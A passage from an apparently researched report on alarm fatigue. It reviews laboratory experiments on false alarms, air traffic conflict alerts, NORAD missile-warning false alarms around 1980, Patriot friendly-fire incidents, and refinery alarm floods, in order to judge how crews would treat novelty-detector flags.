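| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds | One task | Checked nearly all alarms |
| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds | One task | Checked most alarms |
| 4 | 60 | About 8 seconds | Two tasks | Ignored most alarms |

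The first experiment produced a strong cry-wolf effect. Of the 35 students whose alarms had a precision of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. This mixture of strategies produced average response rates that looked like almost perfect probability matching. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the best strategy when precision was below 50% was to ignore every alarm, and the students who ignored the most came closest to it.

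When students could check the alarms, the effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students at 10% or 30% precision, only two ignored more than half their alarms in the second half of the second experiment, and none ignored more than 90%. Students made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision and 87% at 90% precision, where many acted without checking.

Checking reduced the students' other work. At precisions of 50% and below, they completed 19% fewer chemical orders than in the first experiment. At 10% precision, a check gained only 0.4 points on average over ignoring the alarm, while an order was worth 1.5 points. Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking". The students accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container but not a 10% risk of passing a bad one, although the penalties were equal. The same bias would be useful in missile warning, where missing a real threat is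 far worse than making an unnecessary check.

In the third experiment, making the check almost twice as long reduced checking only slightly. Adding another task in the fourth experiment reduced it much more. At 10% precision, the students left most alarms unanswered, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. At 30%, checking was still the most common response. This suggests that a duty crew is most likely to ignore a flag that arrives during other urgent work. The results are weaker evidence about long investigations, because even the slower check took 14 seconds, and students who will give up 14 seconds for an alarm that is probably false might not give up 90 minutes.

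### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished two kinds of dependence on a warning system in papers from 2001 and 2004: compliance, which means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which means carrying on without precautions as long as it stays silent. A crew using a novelty detector complies when it investigates a flagged event and relies on the detector when it accepts the classifier's label on an unflagged one.

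In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed events should reduce only reliance. In the invented system, a hundred false flags a year give people reason to doubt the flags, but no reason to trust the system less when it raises none.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two are independent. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centered while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms caught all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms, a precision of 56%. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

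| Group | Seconds to respond to a failure with a true alarm | Tracking error before any alarm or failure |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.91 | about 100 to 130 |
| Perfect alarm | 0.41 | about 100 to 130 |
| Many false alarms | 1.69 | 243 |
| Many misses | 0.37 | 182 |

(The first group has no alarms, so its time comes from the same failures without one. The tracking averages for the first two groups are 98 and 131, but the text appears to have swapped them.)

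False alarms clearly damaged compliance. Students whose system gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect system, and they were slower than students with no alarm. They still acted on 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, so they were evidently checking the gauge before pressing the key. Misses did not harm compliance. Students whose system missed problems but never gave false alarms knew that any alarm was real, and they responded at once.

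The disputed result is the tracking error. During the silent seconds at the start of a trial, students with many false alarms had no need to watch the gauge, because their alarm never missed a failure. But they tracked much worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching it anyway. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance, and do more harm overall than misses.

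Another possible explanation is that the students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which need not involve any distrust of silence. The alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between five and 12 seconds after the start, so they had good reason to expect one and knew it might well be false. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it fitted poorly with the slow responses. They also suggested that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. An analysis of the trials without an alarm or a failure gave the same result, but the group with many false alarms had only eight such trials per student.

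Other experiments disagree about how far the harm from false alarms extends. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an earlier simulation of drone flights, tracked participants' eyes. Dixon and colleagues report that many false alarms drew attention toward the monitored gauges and away from other tasks, although the experiment had little statistical power. Manzey and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) gave student pilots a traffic alert more prone to false alarms. The pilots complied with it less but performed better on the flying task.

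The difference may depend on what people do with an alarm they distrust. Their other work suffers if they double-check it, but they have more time for that work if they ignore it. In Manzey's first experiment, where students couldn't check the alarms, they completed more orders when precision was low. This advantage disappeared in the second experiment, where they usually did check. So a crew whose other work is going well may be handling false flags efficiently, or may have stopped looking at them.

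Misses can also quickly make people rely less on an alarm system. In Manzey's second experiment, students hardly ever checked containers without an alarm when 98% of them were good, but they checked about 40% of them when only 93% were good. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, the same change led students to check only about 9%. A missile warning crew would seldom learn from misses in this way, because it may never find out that an unflagged event was unfamiliar.

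### Overlooking what is rare

People also miss rare things when no alarm is involved. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, published in *Nature* in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Searchers who seldom found anything gave up sooner. Researchers call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, and it matters for jobs such as screening luggage and reading mammograms.

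The low-prevalence effect is easy to confuse with distrust of alarms because both cause operators to miss events after long uneventful periods. An operator who distrusts the detector opens the flagged data late or not at all, while one affected by low prevalence opens it but looks too briefly and overlooks what is there. An operator affected by low prevalence may trust the detector completely, so evidence that it works well would not help.

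A novelty detector should reduce the low-prevalence effect, since it raises the share of unfamiliar events among those the crew examines from 0.1% to 8%. But 8% is still low. In Wolfe's experiment, searchers missed more than twice as many targets at 10% prevalence as at 50%. If the same held for infrared data, a crew that opened every flag would still overlook some of the unfamiliar events that were flagged.

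### What air traffic controllers do

The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control. Controllers' radar displays show a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. Many of these predictions are wrong, and some people had partly blamed collisions on controllers who no longer took the alerts seriously.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar data and controllers' actions around 495 real alerts. Of these, 45% were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% between control centers. Controllers at the centers with the most false alerts did not miss more true alerts or respond to them later, as they would have if false alerts had taught them to ignore the system. They left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no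 evidence that those alerts were true. Often the controllers had changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports 497 alerts at five facilities, 47% of them false, and reaches the same conclusion.

This is strong evidence because the controllers were professionals with long experience of the alerts, and lives depended on their work. But between 42% and 72% of the alerts at each center were true, so the study doesn't show how controllers would treat alerts with a precision of 8%. A comparison of five centers could also miss a small effect. The field study conflicts with the laboratory results less than it first appears to, because Getty's participants also responded quickly at a precision of 39%, and Manzey's students rarely ignored alarms at 50% if they could check them.

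The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requested *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The researchers listened to recordings of what controllers told pilots around the time of 607 conflict alerts and 178 warnings that an aircraft was too low. At the centers that handle aircraft en route, controllers responded to only 38% of conflict alerts and 9% of low-altitude warnings. At facilities near airports, they responded to 56% and 39%.

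Most of the missing responses had innocent explanations. About half the aircraft in the conflict alerts were on military, training or similar flights, which often follow plans agreed with controllers in advance. In en route airspace, 31% of conflict alerts lasted no longer than a single 12-second radar update, too short for any response to take effect. When controllers acted on a conflict, they did so before the alert 67% of the time. In a larger sample of 1,573 conflict alerts and 480 low-altitude warnings, none led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a breach of the separation rules that is the controller's fault.

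A record without errors is reassuring but can't rule out rare errors. As with a flag-free test, after 1,573 alerts without an error we can be 95% confident only that errors follow fewer than about one alert in 520. The harm people fear from alarm fatigue (slower, rarer or more careless responses after long exposure to alarms that mostly need no action) could easily be rarer than that.

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisance alarms, which called for no action from the controller even if they were technically correct. They warned that so many could desensitize controllers. The estimate matches the share of alerts that controllers either left unanswered or had already dealt with. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a later paper by the same team, gives 62% for en route conflict alerts and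 44% for those near airports, exactly the shares that received no response. Neither method can detect a cry-wolf effect, because an alert that a desensitized controller wrongly ignored would count as a nuisance alarm.

A more extreme case comes from West Africa. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness*, had experts review 315 conflict alerts from the region's upper airspace over 11 months, or about one a day. The experts judged 313 of them false, a precision of 0.6%. Diack and colleagues warn that frequent false alerts that sound the same as the system's other alarms might lead controllers to disregard them all. This is plausible, but a count of false alerts doesn't show that it has happened.

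### Why the laboratory and the control room differ

Controllers watch the aircraft on radar, know their flight plans and can often see a conflict developing before the software detects it, so an alert is a second opinion for them. Manzey's students also rarely ignored alarms once they could consult other data.

The advantage shrinks when the situation is hard to picture. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers relied more on the alert system, but complied with it less, when the paths of two aircraft made the conflict difficult to visualize. Novelty flags may often be hard to picture too. An operator can see that two aircraft are converging, but may not see why an infrared event scores 1.6 when the threshold is 1.5.

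Checking also takes little effort for a controller, who is already looking at the display that shows the alert. In Dixon's experiment, reading the gauge took mental arithmetic and pulled attention away from the joystick. At a precision of 56%, well within the range of the air traffic centers, this slowed the students by more than a second. Manzey's students accepted a longer check when they had one other task but often skipped it when they had two. Operators' responses seem to depend on what they have to give up in order to check.

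False alarms may also do less damage when the operator can see what caused them. An air traffic controller may get an unnecessary alert because two aircraft are flying toward each other before one turns away as planned, or because military jets are in close formation. Such an alert confirms that the software is monitoring the right thing. A false alarm with no visible cause gives the operator no reason to expect the next one to be better. This would help explain the calm response in air traffic control, although neither the field studies nor Manzey's experiments separated understandable false alarms from baffling ones. By this reasoning, a flag on an unusually hot forest fire should reduce the detector's credibility less than a flag on a fire that looks like any other.

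### Reasonable discounting and harmful habit

Operators are using the evidence correctly when they treat a flag that is right 8% of the time less urgently than one that is right 80% of the time. Whether it is reasonable to ignore the flag altogether depends on how much worse it is to miss an event than to make a needless check. In the invented system, 100 flags a year are false and nine are right, so answering all of them is worthwhile if missing an unfamiliar event is more than about 11 times as bad as a needless check. For Manzey's students, the two errors were equally bad, so they were right to ignore such alarms when they couldn't check them. For a missile warning crew, a missed event is likely to be far worse than a needless check, and ignoring the flags would be a mistake.

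The overall response rate can't distinguish reasonable discounting from harmful habit. Suppose two crews each investigate 44 of the year's 109 flags:

| | Unfamiliar events investigated, out of 9 | False flags investigated, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew A | 8 | 36 |
| Crew B | 4 | 40 |

Crew A takes a quick look at each flag and drops those with an obvious explanation, such as a known fire. Crew B investigates when it has time or feels that a flag is due. Both crews respond to 40% of flags, but crew B catches half as many unfamiliar events because it chooses flags no better than chance. If crew A had also chosen at random, it would have had less than a 1 in 200 chance of catching eight or more of the nine. One year of records could therefore be enough to tell such different crews apart, provided that someone later establishes which of the uninvestigated flags were right. Wickens and colleagues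 applied essentially this test when they asked whether the unanswered alerts were true.

Changes over time can also help show whether a crew ignores flags out of habit or because few of them are right. A crew that discounts flags because of their low precision should respond more often when precision improves. If engineers raise the threshold so that one flag in three is right instead of one in 12, and the crew still ignores the same share as before, habit is the more likely explanation. If precision and workload stay the same for a year but the crew responds more slowly and spends less time on each check, it is not reacting to new evidence about the detector.

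These comparisons require a log of when the operator first opened the data, which other sources they consulted, how long they looked, when they cleared the flag and what else was happening at the time. Clearing a flag within three seconds without opening any other data could be sensible if the cause was visible at a glance. But a long series of such clearances, spread evenly over easy and difficult events, would suggest that the operator is clearing flags by reflex.

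### From students to duty crews

The experiments compress years of alarms into an hour. In Dixon's experiment, students in the false-alarm group heard 72 alarms in 40 minutes. An operator of the invented event-level system who works a quarter of the shifts would need more than two and a half years to see as many flags. Manzey's students knew their alarm's exact error rates from the start. In Dixon's experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show students whether they had been right. A crew may wait days to learn whether a flag was false, and sometimes it won't find out.

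Students can therefore adjust to an alarm's precision much faster than a crew could. The experiments are good evidence that people notice precision and act on it, that they check more when they can, and that extra work makes them check less. These findings recur across several tasks, and the third is unlikely to result from the participants being students, since professionals also have limited attention. The exact percentages are less useful because Manzey's students could earn a bonus of at most 15 euros and lost as much for a false alarm as for a miss, while a duty crew has training, written procedures, colleagues on the same shift and far more at stake.

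Short sessions may also miss the effects that matter most over years. In Manzey's second experiment, students ignored slightly fewer alarms in the second half than in the first. We can't infer much from that about boredom in the third year of a posting, or about what new operators pick up from experienced colleagues who no longer bother with the flags. Experiments with professionals solve only part of this problem and tend to be small. *Evaluations of conflict probe alert reliability requirements* (2016), an FAA simulation of imperfect conflict alerts, had eight air traffic controllers complete 12 sessions each.

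The other large gap is at low precision. The lowest precision that Manzey and colleagues tested was 10%, and Bliss went no lower than 25%. The invented event-level system, at 8%, is just below this range, and a system with rarer unfamiliar events or a scan-level detector could be far below it. The West African control center comes closest to these conditions, with professional staff, one alert a day and a precision under 1%. A planner would learn more about duty crews from comparing how quickly its controllers open and resolve those alerts with how quickly they handle alerts from their more accurate systems than from another hour-long experiment with students.

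## What missile warning and air defense crews experienced

American missile warning crews have handled far more alarms than any student in a laboratory, and nearly all of those alarms were harmless. Public counts exist for the years around 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the most useful account. The two senators investigated NORAD's warning system after a faulty computer part twice caused false indications of a Soviet missile attack.

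Their figures don't include novelty flags. The satellites of the time compared each heat source with infrared signatures of Soviet missiles seen before, so the system reacted to events that resembled a known missile. Like a crew with a novelty detector, though, these crews had to keep checking notices that almost never mattered.

### Three kinds of conference

Four command posts shared the work: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and the Pentagon center's alternate in Maryland. When the data showed any sign of a threat, or were merely ambiguous, the posts conferred in up to three stages:

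1. **Missile display conference.** The duty officers at the four posts evaluate the data until NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat to North America.
2. **Threat assessment conference.** More senior people join, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and may order first precautions to protect the forces.
3. **Missile attack conference.** All senior personnel join, including the President. By October 1980 no such conference had ever taken place.

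*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval officer's thesis, adds that a duty officer at any of the four posts could call a display conference. NORAD's commander then reported either high or low confidence that the threat was real. High confidence required confirmation by two kinds of sensor.

### The conferences as a series of filters

Hart and Goldwater's counts cover 18 months. They separate routine display conferences from those that officers called because a detection might threaten North America.

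| | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 | 3,703 |
| Display conferences on possible threats | 78 | 69 | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Display conferences of both kinds per day | 4.4 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Average wait between possible threats | 4.7 days | 2.6 days | 3.7 days |
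| Share of display conferences on possible threats | 4.8% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Threat assessment conferences as a share of possible threats | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.7% |

About one display conference in 26 concerned a possible threat. If every threat assessment conference grew out of one of these, about one possible threat in 37 went on to the second stage. About one display conference in 960 got that far, and none of those that did concerned an attack.

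An officer who worked a quarter of the shifts in 1979 would have sat through about 400 display conferences, including about 20 on a possible threat. At that rate, the officer would have seen a threat assessment conference roughly once every two years.

The conferences probably took up little of each shift. Barrett and colleagues, in their model of accidental nuclear war, assume that a display conference takes between one and six minutes to resolve, most likely three and a half. If routine conferences also took about three and a half minutes, the posts spent about 43 minutes a day on them in the first half of 1980. The record is therefore useful evidence about long exposure to harmless alarms, but not about alarms that arrive faster than a crew can handle them.

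### What set off a routine conference

Hart and Goldwater trace all 3,703 routine conferences to two sources. In some cases the sensors had detected phenomena in the atmosphere or on the ground that give off heat much as a missile does. In others someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor, and the posts conferred because the change might produce unusual data. Conferring after sensor changes would also suit a novelty detector, since its flags are likely to come in bursts then.

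Many of the physical detections must have been real missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1985 that the Pentagon center started a display conference when sensors detected a launch, and that the system followed this routine for foreign launches in general. According to Marsh, NORAD did so even when intelligence had given advance notice of a missile test, calculating an impact point as for any other launch and using the occasion to test its own system.

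The number of conferences depended partly on how sensitive the system was. Hart and Goldwater write that it had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its users with irrelevant information, and they call this balance "a continuing problem". It was still a problem three decades later. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, examines a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction that newer rules may have replaced. The instruction lists aurora, solar glare and interference among the background noise that operators must distinguish from a launch. It says the relationship between detecting events and raising anomalous reports can be adjusted, but that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

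The routine counts leave out false data from computers and communications equipment. NORAD spokesmen told the senators that such faults might occur two or three times a year. They had to estimate because nobody had kept records of these faults before June 1980, even though they produced the alarms that no real event had triggered.

### Seven years of counts

Marsh obtained NORAD's figures for a longer period:

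| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Possible threats as a share of both | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 2.7% | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 6.5% | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 3.8% | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 6.1% | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 5.5% | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 7.2% | 0 |

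Conferences on possible threats rose from 43 a year to 255, or about five a week. Marsh gives three reasons: more sensitive sensors had come into service and needed testing, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference. Marsh doesn't say how much each contributed, so the increase doesn't show that false alarms became more common.

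Threat assessment conferences stopped while possible threats became more common. There were six for the 340 possible threats of 1977 to 1980, and none for the 659 of the next three years. At the earlier rate we would expect about 12, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. According to Marsh, NORAD had changed its practice. By 1985 its officers first checked with the sensor site, and if it had detected nothing, they would probably go no further. This benign explanation is plausible, but the counts would look the same if officers had simply become reluctant to disturb the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

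All these figures count responses rather than alarms. If officers had become careless and stopped calling conferences about marginal detections, the totals would have fallen and the system would have appeared to improve.

### Were there 20,784 false alarms?

The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, reported that American early warning systems produced 20,784 "false indications" of missile attack from 1977 through 1984, and that more than 5% were serious enough for a second look. Judging by Marsh's table, the total appears to count only routine conferences. Those held from 1977 to 1983 add up to 17,796, which leaves 2,988 for 1984, close to the totals for the preceding years. If the 999 conferences on possible threats were also included, only 1,989 would be left for 1984, far fewer than in any year since 1979. The 999 also equal 5.6% of the routine conferences, which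 is consistent with the "more than 5%".

The Center was therefore most likely counting routine display conferences, and "false indications of missile attack" is a poor description of them. Some were about real missiles that sensors had correctly detected, and others about planned equipment changes. NORAD did not call them false alarms.

Other writers define false alarms differently. Marsh counts one only when the system displays nonexistent missiles heading for territory that the United States defends. Sennott and Crissey, writing earlier, counted every conference on a possible threat. For the same seven years, the number of false alarms is 6 by Marsh's definition, 999 by Sennott and Crissey's, and about 17,800 by the Center's. Barrett and colleagues give the yearly number of missile display conferences as 43 to 255, but that leaves out the routine ones. Anyone who compares a new detector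 with "the NORAD false alarm rate" has to say which rate they mean.

### The four serious cases

Hart and Goldwater list the cause of each threat assessment conference in 1979 and early 1980. We can use their list to check roughly how much a novelty detector would have helped.

- **3 October 1979.** A radar built to spot submarine-launched missiles picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and it reported a launch and an impact. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the Pentagon woke William Odom, an aide to the President's national security adviser, with news of a missile launched off the coast of Oregon. Odom afterward wrote of wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained.
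- **9 November 1979.** Simulated attack data entered the live system.
- **15 March 1980.** Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that launches from there were not unusual, but that the area one missile might reach took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.
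- **3 June 1980.** A bad chip in a communications computer created missiles that no sensor had seen.

The October case closely resembles the invented example of the falling satellite, and a novelty flag might have given the crew reason to distrust the radar's report. In March the missiles were real and the system correctly detected them, so a flag on the odd track would have marked a harmless novelty. Simulated attack data are meant to look like an attack, so a detector might well have classed them as familiar. In June the sensors reported nothing, so a detector monitoring their data would have raised no flag.

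A novelty detector would clearly have helped in only one of these four cases. Four cases are too few to estimate a percentage, but a buyer shouldn't expect a detector to prevent most serious false warnings.

Marsh treats the threat assessment conferences as responses to false alarms and writes that in each case the sensor site detected no launch. That can't be right for March 1980, when the launches were real, or for October 1979, when the mistaken report came from a radar.

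### The night of 3 June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered the bomber crews on alert to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives more detail on the timing. SAC alerted its crews less than two minutes after the first false display. After six minutes SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, and after 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200. A little later the Pentagon's screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

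The chip was in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that the lines were open. They had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers couldn't see the false missile counts that appeared at the other posts.

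Air Force personnel told the Senate investigators that all the command posts had judged the data false within minutes. They had three reasons:

- The sensors had detected no missiles.
- The numbers did not change in the way that a real attack would develop.
- The command posts were seeing different things.

Brown's memo goes a little further and says that the duty officers knew from the start that the alarm was probably false.

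The response continued after the officers had decided there was no threat. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference partly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew this. But such a conference automatically triggered other actions. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off, and did so after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening. SAC's alert lasted 33 minutes.

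The fault also exposed a weakness in Marsh's estimate of how rarely two false alarms would coincide. Marsh assumes one false alarm a year, arriving at random, and calculates about a 1 in 19,500 chance that another follows within 27 minutes. Marsh uses this to show how much safety comes from waiting for a second kind of sensor. But the faulty equipment produced three incidents between 28 May and 6 June, so such alarms do not arrive independently. The equipment also handled messages after NORAD had combined the sensor data, so it could in principle have shown false missiles of every kind at once. The crews were protected because they could also look at the sensors directly.

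### Did the crews become careless?

Some officials feared that crews would start to ignore alerts. In a 1979 State Department memo, Marshal Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that there was "a complacency" about handling them. Brown told Carter in a memo that repeated false alarms must not cause a real one to be ignored. Both concerns were reasonable, but Shulman was advising diplomats on a reply to Moscow, and neither memo describes a crew that ignored an alert.

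The three incidents of 1980 are a small natural experiment, since the same fault confronted the same command posts each time:

| | What appeared | What SAC did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles at SAC and 9,000 at the Pentagon's alternate post, for about six seconds | Took no alert action | Officers recognized an anomaly at once |
| 3 June | Changing numbers of missiles, on and off for about half an hour | Sent crews to their aircraft | SAC ended its alert after 33 minutes |
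| 6 June | Up to 2,020 missiles | Sent crews to their aircraft | SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes |

On 6 June, SAC took the same precaution as three days earlier, although everyone knew about the fault and NORAD was running the equipment to reproduce it. NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data, nobody called a threat assessment conference, and the alert ended in about half the time, which looks more like learning than carelessness.

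SAC's officers had instructions to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack, so they would have sent the crews out even if they thought the display was wrong. The precaution is therefore weak evidence of what they believed. Commanders had learned to discount computer-generated warnings, and after the June incidents they made this a rule instead of leaving it to each shift. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data first, under most conditions. The Joint Chiefs also directed that forces should not move in response to computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat.

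In June 1980, the crews took disagreement between NORAD and the other posts as a sign of false data. Such disagreement is much weaker evidence if the posts also disagree when the data are real. Bowsher (1985), the head of Congress's auditing office, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that the posts' computers still processed data differently and could therefore reach different assessments from identical input. The Air Force had known this since 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences.

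Bowsher also told Congress that false events "have not stopped", but Marsh had written a few months earlier that there had been no false alarms since 1980. Both statements can be true because Marsh defines a false alarm much more narrowly.

### A real attack after false data

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the people in the system had worked properly and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. But they also noted "an air of confusion" after the officers decided the data were wrong, and they asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed stray data. Officers who are looking for a fault may attribute the next signal to it too. They could make this mistake without alarm fatigue, because they would have a good reason to doubt the display.

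A coincidence of this kind was plausible. In the first half of 1980 the command posts held about 12 display conferences a day. If these were independent of the fault and spread evenly over time, there was about a 24% chance that at least one would fall in a given 33-minute period, and about a 0.9% chance that a conference on a possible threat would. If a sensor had picked up a real Soviet test launch during the confusion, the officers would have lost their simplest reason for calling the alarm false.

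The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarizes a similar argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan. Sagan argues that the Pentagon blamed cheap chips and individual errors instead of examining the system's design, and that the false alerts could have turned out worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The 1980 record can't refute the second claim, because every false alarm in it was resolved under fairly favorable conditions.

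The larger gap in the record is that no attack ever came, so an officer who dismissed every sign of attack between 1977 and 1983 would have been right every time. Crews could recognize false data, but we can't determine from the record how likely they were to recognize true data. The published counts also omit how carefully officers checked each display and how many detections they dismissed without a conference, so we can't use them to distinguish a practiced crew from a careless one.

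### Different rules in wartime

The instruction that Hayes examines sets different standards for warning of an attack on North America and for warning troops in a war zone. Strategic warning has to be unambiguous, because a President may act on it. Troops in range of short-range missiles may have so little time to take cover that their commanders prefer a quick warning to a certain one. The instruction calls this "assured" warning and allows for the additional false reports it will produce.

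In peacetime, operators of this war-zone system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce this to one. If an operator sends a report that turns out to be wrong, the unit cancels it and tells the users. The instruction classes failure to release a valid report as a "mission failure", so operators have more reason to avoid missing a report than sending a wrong one.

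False alarm rates from wartime and peacetime are therefore not comparable, even when the data come from the same satellites. Experience does not carry over easily either: the American crews who tracked the missile barrages against Israel in 2024 learned a lot about workload, but little about staying attentive through months in which every alarm is harmless.

### Patriot crews in 2003

In the Iraq war of 2003, some air defense crews put too much trust in Patriot, an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado after the software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile. The three airmen aboard the two aircraft died.

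The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It judged the system a success against ballistic missiles because Patriot units engaged all nine that threatened the areas they defended. But it also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, when people are too slow to judge each track, but in 2003 crews faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

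The board's explanation is a base-rate argument. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so the units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, it would still make that mistake several times in such a war.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot for many years, blamed the crews' uncritical trust in automation on training that taught them routines instead of judgment. Two shootdowns are too few to establish how common that trust was, but they show that false alarms don't always make people ignore an alarm. Unlike the students in the experiments, a Patriot crew that believed a missile was coming at its own radar could neither safely ignore the alarm nor take time to check it.

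A novelty flag could help here if it showed the crew that a track didn't resemble the missiles the software had learned to recognize. But it would have to appear within that minute, and the crew would need a rule for responding to it.

### NORAD's radar filters in 2023

After a Chinese high-altitude balloon crossed North America in early 2023, NORAD loosened its radars' speed filters, which operators call "velocity gates", to show smaller and slower objects. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, had acknowledged that NORAD failed to detect earlier balloons. On 12 February he explained that the radars normally filter out slow objects because birds, weather and other clutter would otherwise fill the screens.

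More objects then appeared, and between 10 and 12 February American fighters shot down three of them, off Alaska, over the Yukon and over Lake Huron. President Biden said a few days later that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or research institutions. The radars had correctly detected all three objects, which were new to air defense crews but harmless.

The new filter setting let crews detect balloons that the old one had missed, but it also showed them more clutter. At the same time, operators were looking harder, and political leaders were more willing to order a shootdown than they had been a month before. The three shootdowns therefore can't show how much the filter change alone added to the crews' work.

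They also provide no evidence about alarm fatigue, which could hardly develop within three days. It would be more likely to appear months later, once slow objects had become routine and nobody expected another balloon.

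## What industrial control rooms learned about alarm load

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have better records of alarm load than warning crews do, and their engineers have used that experience to set numerical limits. In their control rooms, operators watch temperatures, pressures and liquid levels on screens, and software sounds an alarm when a reading crosses a set value. In two accidents almost thirty years apart, alarms arrived faster than the operators could deal with them. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

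### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Operators shut down the neighboring units but kept the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, running. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid could not leave one vessel by its normal route while pumps kept sending more in. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system toward the flare, where the refinery burns off waste gas, and overfilled a drum on the way. About five hours after the trouble began, the drum's outlet pipe failed and released some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded.

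For most of that time, alarms had been sounding every two or three seconds, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a web page by a former HSE inspector. In the last 11 minutes, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. Most of the 2,040 alarms had "high" priority, even though many were only informative, so the operators couldn't pick out the critical ones. They didn't notice the liquid building up in the drum.

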